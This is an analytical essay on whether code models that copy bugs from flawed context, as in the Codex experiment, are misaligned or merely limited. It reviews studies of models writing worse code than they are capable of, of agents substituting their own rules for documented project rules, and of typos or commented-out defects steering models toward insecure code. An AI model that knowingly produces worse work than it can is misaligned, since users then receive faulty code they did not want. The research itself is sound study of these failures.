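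An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of it is that it was directed at that task. "Trying" in this sense requires no will or feeling. Under Harding and Sharadin's test, the output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it wasn't adding, because it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

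By this test, the faulty version of `sum_squares` clearly doesn't count as an attempt at correct code. Repairing the other three functions leaves the description of `sum_squares` unchanged, so the repair shouldn't affect an attempt to satisfy that description. But in the invented case, the model writes `+ 1` after the repair. Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards such faulty outputs before it measures ability, so the failure doesn't count against the model. This is very close to the misalignment reading, on which the model can write correct code but isn't trying to.

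However, a model that is trying but distracted would fail the test too. Someone who proofreads badly next to a loud radio is still trying, even though the radio has nothing to do with the text. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour can't settle which explanation of an output is best, and say researchers may have to look inside the model. They also want the test fixed in advance, to guard against calling every failure a non-attempt, which would make any model count as capable of anything.

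One might doubt that a base model ever tries to write correct code, since "continuing the text" explains everything it does. After clean code, "does what the description asks" and "continues the file in kind" predict much the same program. Their predictions differ after flawed code, where the Codex results favour the second. Codex may therefore have only appeared to have the ability to write correct code, even after clean code. Harding and Sharadin describe a man who seems good at detecting forged vases but is only picking out the ones in the worst condition, which happen to be the forgeries.

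The comparison fails in one respect, because picking out damaged vases takes no expertise in forgery, but continuing a bug-free file with more correct code does take programming ability. The earlier functions don't contain the answer to the next problem, so even if Codex is only "trying" to continue the text, it has to be able to write a correct function to do that well.

Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a model's general ability to do something from its ability to do it in a particular deployment. A model behind a perfect content filter keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, but the system as a whole can't output that text. A user with a broken repository might similarly say that a code model can write the function in general but not in this repository. But a filter is outside the model, while context matching happens inside it, so it is less clear that the code model's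 general ability is intact.

### Separate scores for separate conditions

Instead of deciding which kind of ability is the real one, researchers can measure each on its own. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, do this for models that handle both text and images. They break a complex task into smaller ones and identify which of these depend on others. For each dependent task, they measure the probability of success under three conditions:

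- *Natural capability* is the probability when the model gets no answers to the earlier steps.
- *Intrinsic capability* is the probability when the prompt supplies correct answers to them.
- *Resilience capability* is the probability when the prompt supplies wrong answers.

On tasks that required reasoning, the average score across 12 models rose from 0.41 with no help to 0.72 when the models were given correct earlier answers, so many failures that looked like bad reasoning came from earlier mistakes. Wrong earlier answers lowered every model's scores on perception and spatial tasks but raised the scores of 10 of the 12 models on reasoning tasks.

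The conditions correspond to the three kinds of prompt in the Codex experiment, which had no examples, correct examples or buggy ones. Suppose the model attempts `sum_squares` 100 times in each condition. It succeeds 80 times in an empty file (a natural capability of 0.80), 90 times after three correct functions (an intrinsic capability of 0.90) and 35 times after the three flawed ones (a resilience capability of 0.35). The model can solve the problem after the flawed functions, but it does so much less often than in an empty file, and a user who makes a single request with those functions in the file will probably get the bug.

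The tests that Hu and colleagues ran correspond only partly to the invented file, because the wrong answers in those tests concern steps on which the task depends. If `sum_squares` called a faulty helper function to list the numbers from 1 to n, it would return the wrong total even if its own code were correct. In the invented file, `sum_squares` doesn't use any of the flawed functions, and its description contains all the information needed to write it, so the model could ignore the rest of the file and still get the answer right.

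## Whether the model can tell that correct code is wanted

Ignoring the three flawed functions is right only if the user wants a working `sum_squares`. Most users do, but the teacher preparing a debugging exercise doesn't. The discrimination condition requires that the model can tell these two kinds of user apart, and Chen and colleagues assumed Codex could.

### Misreading the user

Suppose two models each write the faulty `sum_squares` for a programmer who wants a working one. The first misclassifies the file as a debugging exercise. The second correctly identifies it as the work of someone who made mistakes, but this doesn't change the code it writes.

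If the first model can't tell a debugging exercise from an ordinary file, it fails the discrimination condition, while the second model meets it. Under this condition, a model that can't work out what the user wants doesn't count as misaligned, much as under intent alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, counts an assistant as aligned even if they buy apples for an employer who prefers oranges, as long as they are trying to buy what the employer wants.

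A third model falls between these two. It can sort exercises from ordinary files when asked, but doesn't do so while writing code. This model also meets the condition, because the definition requires only that a model be "capable" of telling the situations apart, and it counts latent abilities. Christiano might still call the model aligned if it was trying to help and overlooked the clues.

One way to find out what a model has understood is to ask it what the user wants and compare the answer with its code. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *SWE-Clar* with nine recent models on 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs. Each model first questioned a simulated client about an incomplete request. One copy then wrote the software, while another copy, starting from the same conversation, answered questions about what the client needed. Depending on the model, for 6.1 to 7.8 percent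 of the 512 requirements (roughly 31 to 40), the model answered correctly but its code failed the tests.

These failures resemble the second model's, but some may have other causes. The model may have understood a requirement but lacked the skill to implement it, in which case it fails the capability condition instead. It also answered and wrote the code in separate runs, so it may have missed something when coding that it noticed when answering. A model may also satisfy a requirement that it can't state. Where a model's answer was wrong or had no real content, its code still passed the tests for 33.9 to 68.4 percent of those requirements, depending on the model.

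Codex was not trained to answer questions, so researchers studying a model like it might look at its internal activity instead of asking it. Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, showed four models pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and looked for a consistent difference in the models' internal activity. This difference picked out correct programs better than either the probabilities the models gave them or the models' own statements of confidence. So a model can have information about whether code is correct that doesn't show in what it writes.

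That evidence is useful, but it concerns whether code is correct, not what the user wants. Ribeiro and colleagues count a program as correct if it meets the task description, so the faulty `sum_squares` is as incorrect in the teacher's file as in the programmer's. Testing the discrimination condition this way would require pairs of files whose authors want different things.

### Other things being equal

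A commenter on Beth Barnes's call for research objected that the definition doesn't specify what kind of thing A and B are.

The two outputs being compared could be particular programs, such as the faulty `sum_squares` and one alternative that the user prefers. The user can see both programs in full, so this preference takes everything they care about into account. But the model must then be able to tell when the user wants exactly one program and when they want exactly the other, and users rarely want one exact text. Someone who asks for `sum_squares` would be equally happy with a loop or with Python's built-in `sum` function. The commenter doubted that this version was much use, but allowed that it might be enough to show misalignment in a few outputs.

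A and B could also be properties, such as "working" and "buggy". This makes the condition easier to apply, but a user prefers working code only if other things are equal, and may also want it to be short, clear, elegant or consistent with the rest of the file. For example, if leaving out a check for negative numbers makes a function much shorter, the user might prefer the short, buggy version to a long one that handles every input. The commenter concluded that a model is misaligned only if it could have satisfied the user's preferences better overall and understands well enough how the user would balance them. They thought the Codex experiment would probably meet this stricter condition.

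Barnes had properties in mind and agreed that the definition contains an implicit "all else being equal". Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer. But Barnes found narrower categories simpler to analyse and didn't expect the difference to change many conclusions at the time.

This reply is convincing for `sum_squares`. The correct version is four characters longer, just as clear, and in the same style as the rest of the file. If a model could have written a program that is better in one respect and no worse in any other that matters, we don't need to know how much weight the user gives each respect.

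The reply is weaker for larger jobs, where users want many things at once. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models' performance on stated requirements could drop by 19 percent as the prompt listed more of them. They point out that models have a limited ability to follow instructions and that requirements can conflict. So when a model misses one requirement on a long list, meeting it might have meant missing another. For example, an instruction to follow a repository's existing style can conflict with a requirement to write secure code if the existing code is insecure.

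Barnes also warned that single cases are weak evidence for the discrimination condition, because researchers can pick the ones that suit them. Suppose a test has 50 pairs of files, each with one file from a programmer who wants working code and one from a teacher who wants a bug. Someone who labels every file by tossing a coin will get both files right in about 12 pairs. If they published only those pairs, they would seem able to tell what users want. Researchers therefore need to report a model's accuracy over the whole set.

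### Four files

Suppose the file with the three off-by-one errors belongs to a novice, who asks for `sum_squares` with no other instruction. A competent colleague would see that the docstrings describe totals "from 1 to n" while the loops stop one short, and would conclude that the novice had misunderstood `range`. They would write the new function correctly and mention the problem in the others. Anthropic similarly writes in the constitution for its Claude models that someone who asks for one bug fix probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.

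The definition gives the expected verdict here if the model can tell the novice from the teacher. But the two files might be identical, and then neither a model nor a colleague could tell from the file alone which user they were helping. The discrimination condition fails, so the definition doesn't count the faulty function as misaligned. This is odd, because the colleague would still write working code, since far more people want working functions than broken ones. The conditions are only sufficient, so failing one leaves open whether the function is misaligned. A better condition might be that the model can tell which version the user *probably* wants.

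If the novice also asks for correct code, as some of the Codex prompts do, the colleague no longer has to infer that it is wanted. A model meets the condition if it can tell this request from, say, a request for another buggy example. A model that meets the condition but still writes the bug is misaligned under the definition if it could have avoided the bug, so the remaining dispute is over the capability condition.

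The user wants faulty code when the file is a set of deliberately broken functions for testing a bug-finding program. If the file has a name like `bug_finder_tests.py`, a colleague would write a fourth function with a realistic bug, since a working one would spoil the test. The faulty version is then A, the output the user prefers, and a model that copies the off-by-one error has done what the user wants. A model is misaligned if it can tell from the clues that a bug is wanted but writes correct code anyway.

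Researchers need files like this to measure discrimination. A model that always matches its context will get this file right, and one that always writes correct code will get the novice's file right, without either working out what the user wants. A model's code shows that it can tell the two users apart only if it writes a working function for one and a broken function for the other.

The fourth file comes from an old codebase, where it is harder to say which version works. Suppose `sum_to` and `count_multiples` have left out the last number for ten years, and every program that uses them passes n + 1 to make up for it. A program that needs the sum of the squares up to 3 will then call `sum_squares(4)`. The version with `range(1, n)` returns 14, as needed, while the version that matches the docstring returns 30.

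A colleague would check how other programs call the existing functions before writing a new one. If that didn't settle the matter, they would ask. They might then keep the odd behaviour and correct the docstring. What the definition implies depends on what the model can find out:

- If the other programs are in the repository, an agent that can open files is able to discover which version the user needs. Failing to look doesn't excuse it, because the definition requires only the ability.
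- If the other programs are elsewhere and nobody mentions them, the model can't know. It fails the condition whichever version it writes.

The version that the user needs would fail unit tests based on the docstring, so a researcher who relied on those tests could mistake a good decision by the model for context matching.

### How often the answer is unclear

Few users want broken code, but many don't fully specify what working code must do. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that turned out to be necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52 percent could have been inferred from the project. An agent could not have been expected to work out the rest on its own.

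In their example of an inferable requirement, the owner of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the request logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the response got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner never says that each order should be charged only once, but obviously wants that.

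Models meet some kinds of unstated requirement more reliably than others. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on requirements that the prompt left out. In 41.1 percent of cases, the model satisfied the missing requirement at least 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format and 22.9 percent for conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances. Yang and colleagues suggest that models do well on format because these requirements are nearly universal and post-training has built them in.

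None of their tasks involved writing code, but the contrast is relevant to the four files. Working code is a nearly universal requirement, so a post-trained model should be able to infer it from the novice's file. Keeping the old codebase's odd behaviour is more like a conditional requirement. The discrimination condition is therefore a reasonable assumption for a standalone function with a clear docstring, but a much less safe one for a change to a large, old system.

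Recent models still struggle with the harder kind of inference. Liu and colleagues built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent could discover from the project. The user's first instruction covered at most two of them. On the first submission, eight frontier models had completion rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when the instruction listed all five. The models could do much of the work when given the full list, so a lack of programming skill can't explain most of the drop. However, the tasks were chosen to have gaps in their instructions, so the size of the drop doesn't show how often ordinary requests go wrong.

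Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, the agent ran a check whose output showed the violation but changed nothing in response. These 21 come closest to a model that knows what the user needs and doesn't act on it, but an agent can print a result without recognizing what it means.

An agent that can't work out what the user wants can ask. Christiano thinks an aligned assistant would weigh how much the decision matters, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. *ClarEval*, a 2026 benchmark, includes part of this trade-off by penalising redundant questions, and it treats one precise question as more useful than ten vague ones.

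But a model first has to detect that something is unclear. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had difficulty distinguishing complete instructions from incomplete ones. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that models frequently accepted false premises in a prompt. A model with these weaknesses may follow the old codebase's misleading docstring without detecting any need for clarification.

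Models did much better when Li and colleagues required them to clarify the request before coding. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6 percent of the tasks without talking to the client and 49 percent after asking questions. Even with the complete requirements from the start, it completed only 75 percent.

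## Whether flawed context makes correct code harder to write

On the capability-limit reading, a model prompted with flawed code knows exactly what the user wants but can't write it. Chen and colleagues considered and doubted a version of this in which strange input makes Codex perform worse. In a stronger version, flawed code might turn an easy task into a hard one even if the code isn't strange, so success at the easy task wouldn't prove that the model could do the hard one. How plausible this is depends on where the bug is.

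### A bug in a half-written function

In the invented file, the off-by-one errors are in three finished functions, and the model writes the body of `sum_squares` from the beginning. Suppose instead that the user has already typed the first lines of `sum_squares`, including the error, and wants the model to finish it:

```python
def sum_squares(n):
    """Return the sum of the squares of the numbers from 1 to n."""
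    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n):
```

The obvious ending adds `i * i` to the total and returns it, which leaves out the last square. A completion tool that only adds text at the cursor can't change `range(1, n)`. To get the right total, the model has to notice that the loop stops one short and make up for it afterwards:

```python
        total += i * i
    return total + n * n
```

This works, but few programmers would write it, because they would correct the loop instead. The model has to detect the fault, work out its effect and put the repair in an unusual place. It doesn't have to do any of this to write a new function below three faulty ones.

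A model's ability to write `sum_squares` in an empty file is good evidence that it has the skill to write it below buggy functions, since the same code is correct in both places. It is poor evidence that the model could correctly finish a half-written, buggy version, where that code no longer fits. Failing to finish that version correctly is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than failing to write the function below buggy ones. An agent that can edit the file has an easier task because it can correct the loop in the half-written version.

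### Completing code that contains a wrong operator

*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models of that time finished half-written code that contained a mistake. It calls these mistakes "potential" bugs because unfinished code isn't yet right or wrong.

They built two sets of tasks. For buggy-HumanEval, they took reference solutions from HumanEval and replaced one operator with its opposite, such as `+` with `-` or `!=` with `==`. They kept the altered solutions that failed a test and cut each one off somewhere after the change. This gave 1,896 unfinished functions from 107 problems, each paired with the same lines in their original form. Buggy-FixEval uses real mistakes from 292 pairs of programming contest submissions. In each pair, the contest site rejected one program and accepted a later one by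 the same person. The model receives the problem statement and the first half of one of the two programs.

The table gives single-attempt pass rates for two sizes of CodeGen, a family of code models from Salesforce. In the middle column, the models had the problem description but not the half-written code.

| Model and task set | Correct first lines | First lines removed | Faulty first lines |
|---|---|---|---|
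| CodeGen 2B, buggy-HumanEval | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| CodeGen 16B, buggy-HumanEval | 68.9% | 20.2% | 4.4% |
| CodeGen 2B, buggy-FixEval | 37.8% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| CodeGen 16B, buggy-FixEval | 49.4% | 17.6% | 8.0% |

One wrong operator cut the smaller model's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval by more than 50 percentage points. That drop overstates how much of its own ability the model failed to use, because the correct first lines contain part of the answer. The middle column better shows what the model could do by itself. Dinh and colleagues argue that a well-behaved model should do at least as well with the faulty lines as without them, since it can ignore them. By that standard, the smaller model fell about 6 points short and the larger one about 16.

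In 25 of the contest programs, no completion could have been correct, because the faulty half would print a wrong answer for some input whatever code followed it. The capability condition fails in these cases because no better output was possible.

When CodeGen 2B failed, its most common ending was, in 90 percent of the cases, the same as the one it wrote after the correct lines, so it was usually not copying the bug or writing confused code. Dinh and colleagues also took the endings it wrote after faulty lines and attached them to the correct lines. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8 percent of the resulting programs passed, not far below the 54.9 percent for endings written after the correct lines. The model mostly wrote good code but didn't account for the mistake above it. Context matching doesn't explain this, since the new code didn't resemble the faulty code in quality. On buggy-FixEval only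 4.6 percent passed, but there the two halves come from different versions of a program and may not fit together.

The model occasionally worked around the mistake. One function checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together, and the altered version had `if idx == idx2` where the original had `!=`. An obvious completion would have compared each number only with itself. The model instead wrote `continue` to skip that case and put the comparison after it.

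There is also some evidence that models had the information they needed to notice the mistake. Dinh and colleagues searched for suspicious lines by looking for tokens to which a model gave a much lower probability than its preferred alternative. The line with the largest gap was the buggy one about 82 percent of the time on buggy-HumanEval and 53 percent on buggy-FixEval. But an unlikely operator isn't always wrong, and a model that locates an odd line still has to write code that compensates for it.

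CodeGen 2B's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval rose from 3.1 to 24.9 percent when a second model rewrote the suspicious line before CodeGen continued. It rose to 23.6 percent when a repair model was run on the finished program instead. On the contest programs, deleting the half-written code worked better than either method. Repairing the finished program can also damage good code. It cut the pass rate from 54.9 to 27.7 percent when the first lines were correct.

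Newer models also do worse when they start from faulty code, even in tasks where they are free to change it. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on adapting existing code that contained errors because it didn't fit its new surroundings. GPT-4o succeeded 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 68.7 percent when it wrote the code from scratch, and DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar drop. *Large Language Models for Programming* (2026) found that models were better at solving a problem from scratch than at fixing someone's failed attempt, by about 15 percentage points for one small model. Someone who asks for a fix wants working code, so these failures are hard to blame on a misunderstood request. They suggest that having to work with faulty code can make correct code harder for a model to write.

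### Making the same mistakes as programmers

A model can also reproduce a bug that it hasn't been shown. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and asked them to continue. They classed each model's first new line by whether it more closely resembled the historical bug or its later fix, and left out lines that resembled neither.

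The models averaged 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones each. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, was also nearly even, with 192 correct and 178 buggy. Guo and colleagues report that 44.44 percent of the buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, although pooling their counts for the seven models gives about 40 percent. The share ranged from 15 percent for Gemma 7B to 83 percent for GPT-4o.

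The near-even split may partly reflect the scoring, because Guo and colleagues measured text similarity and didn't run the code. A bug and its fix often differ by a single word, so a model that writes a plausible line but is no better than chance at choosing the correct version would end up closer to the bug about half the time. Some of the lines counted as buggy may also have worked.

The model could have produced the identical bugs by copying from the context, by recalling them from training, or by making the same mistake as the original programmers because the code is hard to write. Copying is the least likely explanation because the context stopped before the faulty line, though earlier code in the file may have contained something similar.

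Guo and colleagues favour memory as the explanation. Defects4J is well known and its projects are public, so the models may have seen the faulty versions in training. They repeated the test on bugs from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. GPT-4o's share of identical bugs fell from 83 percent to about 21 percent. This suggests memory explains much of its original share, although the newer bugs come from a different collection and may differ in other ways. Gemma's share rose from 15 to 19 percent, so memory probably explains little of it.

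Some of the rest could be because the same code is hard for both programmers and models. In one case, a programmer needed the outlines of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, but used `p1` for both, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. This mistake is easy to make when writing two nearly identical lines. The models also did worse on lines that had historically been buggy than on ordinary lines with a similar structure. GPT-4's output exactly matched the correct line 12 percent of the time on the historically buggy lines and 30 percent on the ordinary ones.

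If bugs collect in code that is hard to get right, a model may write worse code near real bugs because the task is harder, even if the bugs themselves have no effect. Studies of existing projects have to rule this out. The Codex experiment avoids the problem because it used the same tasks after correct and buggy examples.

### Irrelevant functions and stray characters

Code unrelated to the task can also mislead a model. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, put an unrelated function before each HumanEval problem. The function had a normal description, but its body was a single useless line such as `pass` or `return False`. Codex's success rate fell from 32.9 percent to between 2.4 and 10.6 percent, depending on the line.

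Adding one irrelevant function left Codex almost unable to solve the problems, but this supports the capability-limit reading less strongly than it first seems to, because Codex mostly made the same mistake. On average, it repeated the useless line word for word in 81 percent of its answers, compared with 4.5 percent when the extra function was absent. Unrelated functions also don't always cause trouble, as the correct examples in Chen and colleagues' experiment show.

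In a separate experiment, Jones and Steinhardt tested Codex for anchoring, the human tendency to stay too close to a starting value. This time the extra function had the right name and began like the correct solution, but ended with wrong lines, such as a loop that printed each input. Codex's success rate fell again. When the prompt included at least one line of the correct solution, between 32 and 61 percent of Codex's answers contained the start of the loop, often mixed with parts of a real solution. In a few cases, Codex used the loop in a program that worked. It was still making some progress on the problem, unlike when it copied `pass`.

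Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect the code a model writes. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) changed single letters, groups of three letters or whole tokens in requests for code, then tested whether the resulting programs worked and were secure. When asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a chosen folder, DeepSeek-Coder originally included a check to stop files from being written outside that folder. It left the check out when "otherwise," in the description was changed to "otherwiseV".

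The effect of typos may be the best evidence for the capability-limit reading, because a random typo gives the model no reason to think anyone wants insecure code. Sternfeld and colleagues also found significant effects when they drew ten answers per prompt at a higher temperature, so the result isn't a fluke of sampling. They tested openly available models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may be less affected.

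Typos sometimes improved the code. In another task, changing one letter or token in the words "user ID" often led Qwen3-Coder to add a safety check it had previously left out. Overall, the changes did more harm than good. For most sensitive words, only a few of the 18 changes the researchers tried had an effect, so the exact typo mattered as well as its position.

Sternfeld and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, whether the code would be both working and secure. The classifiers scored 0.753 for flaws such as a missing check on user input and 0.674 for flaws such as a weak encryption setting, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers suggest that a model determines the overall structure of a function early but selects individual settings only when it reaches them. If so, a typo in the request could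 disrupt the structure of a whole function, while a bad example nearby could affect a single setting.

DeepSeek-Coder wrote the secure version when the typo was absent, so its failure, like the tired programmer's slip, can count as misalignment under the capability-gap definition, although most people would call it brittleness.

### Faulty code in comments

Programmers often disable a piece of code by turning it into a comment, which the computer does not run. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether faulty code in comments still affects AI tools. They took 1,000 Python files containing a known defect, cut out the defective lines and asked the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. In some versions of each file, they put the defective lines back nearby as a comment. An automatic scanner then checked whether the original defect had returned.

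Each assistant ran with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The defective comment increased the number of defects by 21 to 25 percent on average, and by up to 58 percent in some positions. Even without the comment to show them the defect, the assistants wrote it in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 files.

Huang and colleagues controlled for distraction by replacing the defective comment with a random piece of commented-out code of the same length that had no defect. This always led to fewer defects than the defective comment did. In Copilot, when the random comment was above the gap, the number of defects was about the same as with no comment. In other positions and in Cursor the number often differed, so irrelevant comments had some effect. But extra text alone can't explain the effect of the defective comments.

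The control does not show how much the defect itself mattered. The defective comment held the same lines that had been in the gap, while the random comment had nothing to do with the task. The assistants may have followed the defective comment because it was relevant, and they might have followed a corrected version just as readily. Comparing the defective lines with a repaired copy would test this. Commented-out code is also an ambiguous signal, since programmers sometimes keep it because they plan to restore it.

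Two further tests make simple copying or a misunderstanding less likely explanations. When Huang and colleagues deleted the second half of each defective comment, the assistants still produced more defects than they did with no comment, so they must often have filled in the missing part themselves. Labelling the comment "Vulnerable" didn't remove the effect either. Telling the assistants not to refer to the commented-out code reduced defects by 5 to 22 percent.

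### Specific errors and general confusion

If flawed code in the prompt worsens a model's output by confusing the model, then equally odd but correct code should worsen it about as much, and the model's errors should vary instead of matching the flaw in the prompt.

The evidence on neighbouring code mostly goes against both predictions. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, random comments did less harm than defective ones. Sun and colleagues found that insecure neighbouring code made little difference when its flaws couldn't apply to the new task. Codex repeated the specific useless line it had just read. However, none of these experiments tested odd but correct code, such as working functions with baffling names and roundabout logic. Huang and colleagues also looked only for the original defect, so they would have missed most other kinds of error.

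Someone who holds the capability-limit reading can reply that errors that match the context may also come from a lack of skill. An inexperienced choir singer standing next to a loud soprano often drifts onto the soprano's tune while trying to hold their own part. A code model might similarly be unable to avoid following nearby code. That inability would itself be a capability limit, so finding that errors match the context doesn't refute this reading.

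Defenders of the misalignment reading can answer that if buggy context only made correct code harder to write, more skilled models should have less trouble with it. In the Codex experiment, the gap between results with clean and buggy prompts grew with model size, although that may partly be because the smallest models had few correct answers to lose. Defenders can also point out that telling Codex to write correct code helped slightly. But a small improvement fits both readings, since the instruction might also help a model that was struggling with distracting context. A large improvement would be harder to explain as a capability limit, because telling a model to write correct code doesn't teach it how to program.

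## Whether repeating the flaw is correct prediction, and whether that excuses it

The correct-prediction reading makes two claims. The first is the factual claim that buggy code tends to follow buggy code, so a model that continues buggy code with more bugs has predicted well. The second is a claim about standards, that nothing has gone wrong when a model built to predict does so well. Neither depends on flawed context making programming harder. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, so each needs its own argument.

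### What the training penalty rewards

Suppose that, in files that open in a certain way, the next token is buggy 22 percent of the time and correct 78 percent of the time. If the model gives the buggy token a probability of q, its average training penalty on these files (the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token) is:

−0.22 ln q − 0.78 ln(1 − q)

The average penalty is lowest when 0.22/q = 0.78/(1 − q), which means q = 0.22, and it is then 0.53. It rises to 0.69 if the model gives each token a probability of one half, and to 1.02 if the model gives the buggy token only 1 percent. The same reasoning works for any other frequency, so a model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match how often each token comes next. Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule.

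A model that nearly always predicted correct code would do badly in training, because programmers make mistakes more often than that. Training also rewards a model for using any clue that improves its predictions, including clues about the author's skill.

### Careful and careless authors

Suppose that 70 percent of authors are careful and write a bug in 10 percent of their functions, while the other 30 percent are careless and write one in 50 percent. A model that knows these figures and recognises bugs perfectly should make the following predictions about the next function in a file:

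| What the file contains so far | Chance that the author is careless | Chance of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 22% |
| Three correct functions | 7% | 13% |
| Three buggy functions | 98% | 49% |

The 22 percent is an average over the two kinds of author: 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5.

For the last row, a careful author has a 0.1³ = 0.001 chance of writing three buggy functions in a row, and a careless one has a 0.5³ = 0.125 chance. Multiplying by how common each kind of author is gives 0.0007 and 0.0375. An author who has written three buggy functions is therefore careless with probability 0.0375/(0.0007 + 0.0375), or about 98 percent. The chance that the fourth function is also buggy is 0.018 × 0.1 + 0.982 × 0.5, or about 49 percent.

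After three correct functions, the weights are 0.7 × 0.9³ = 0.5103 for careful authors and 0.3 × 0.5³ = 0.0375 for careless ones. The author is probably careful, and the chance of a bug in the next function falls to about 13 percent.

So even a perfect predictor would write almost four times as many bugs after buggy functions as after correct ones. A worse predictor might show a smaller difference. A model that can't tell buggy functions from correct ones predicts a 22 percent chance of a bug whatever the earlier functions were. A model that uses only the latest function predicts 37 percent after a buggy one and 18 percent after a correct one, a gap of about 20 percentage points. For a model that uses all three functions, the gap is nearly 37 points. The average penalty on the next function falls from 0.53 to 0.51 to 0.49 across these three models, so training favours the one with the widest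 gap. Rohin Shah could therefore be right that larger models copy more bugs because they are better at picking up the link between earlier bugs and later ones.

Making the same mistake three times is stronger evidence that a programmer will make it again than making three unrelated mistakes. Suppose that 3 percent of programmers misunderstand `range` and get the end of the loop wrong 90 percent of the time, while everyone else gets it wrong 2 percent of the time. Before seeing any of a programmer's code, the chance of an off-by-one error is under 5 percent. After three in a row, it is about 90 percent. On these figures, the faulty `sum_squares` in the invented file is easily the best prediction.

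The same approach suggests why telling Codex to write correct code helped only slightly. A pure predictor treats the instruction as more text in the file, so the instruction should lower the chance of a bug only to the extent that similar comments accompany better code in the training data. That link may be weak if programmers mostly write such comments in files that already have problems.

### Probabilities and finished programs

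A well-calibrated model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but whether its programs match them too depends on how the software samples. At temperature 1, a model that gives a bug a probability of 49 percent will write it in about 49 percent of attempts. Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which strongly favours the more likely token.

If a single token decides between the buggy and the correct version, lowering the temperature to 0.2 reduces the bug rate after three buggy functions only from 49 to 46 percent. After three correct functions, the rate drops from 13 percent to less than one in 10,000. The gap between the two rates therefore grows from nearly 37 points to 46, although the model's predictions are the same. In the `range` example, where the bug has a probability of 90 percent, the model at this temperature would write the correct version fewer than twice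 in 100,000 attempts.

Sampling at a low temperature suppresses a bug if the model gives it less than even odds, and makes it nearly certain if the model gives it clearly more. Whoever runs the model chooses the temperature. The model's probabilities can therefore correctly predict how often programmers write the bug even when its output doesn't match that rate. If programmers get a loop right one time in ten, a model that predicts this correctly could get it right only once in tens of thousands of samples at a low temperature.

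### How much copying the data warrants

A model may also copy bugs more often than its training data justifies. In the example with careful and careless authors, the predicted chance of another bug should never exceed 50 percent, however many buggy functions the prompt contains, because even careless authors get half their functions right. A model that predicted 80 percent would overestimate that chance, so its copying would not be correct prediction. This might happen if the model had learned a general habit of repetition from text where repetition is common and applied it to bugs.

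It is hard to tell from a model's output alone whether it is copying too much or predicting correctly. Jones and Steinhardt found that Codex tends to repeat a useless line from an unrelated function, which looks like excessive copying. But public repositories also contain templates in which every function is an empty stub to be filled in later, and in such a file another stub is a good prediction. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to count what follows such functions in the training data.

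If almost no real file looks like the buggy prompts in the Codex experiment, there is no real frequency of bugs for the model to match, and whether its prediction is "correct" depends on which other files we treat as similar. We would expect more bugs if we chose files by careless programmers, and probably fewer if we chose files with detailed docstrings and worked examples.

The calculations above also rest on the empirical assumption that bugs cluster. If every programmer wrote bugs at random and at the same rate, three buggy functions would not help predict whether the fourth has a bug. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites some evidence of clustering from an earlier study of small mistakes in Java projects. That study found the mistakes more often in code that the same developer had modified, particularly when the developer wrote large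 chunks at once, perhaps because long stretches of work strain attention.

Earlier bugs can help predict later ones whether bugs cluster because of carelessness, tiredness, a tight deadline or a difficult project. But the argument depends on how much more likely a bug becomes after three others, and the study doesn't give that number. A small amount of clustering would justify only a small gap.

### Places where programmers slipped

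Jesse and colleagues came closer to measuring what models predict by using 16,899 single-statement bugs that programmers had made and later fixed in open-source Java projects. They gave Codex the code that came before each faulty statement and checked whether it wrote the historical bug or the later fix. The larger of the two Codex models they tested wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. It wrote something else in the other 10,180 cases, and about 90 percent of a sample the researchers checked by hand were wrong in some other way.

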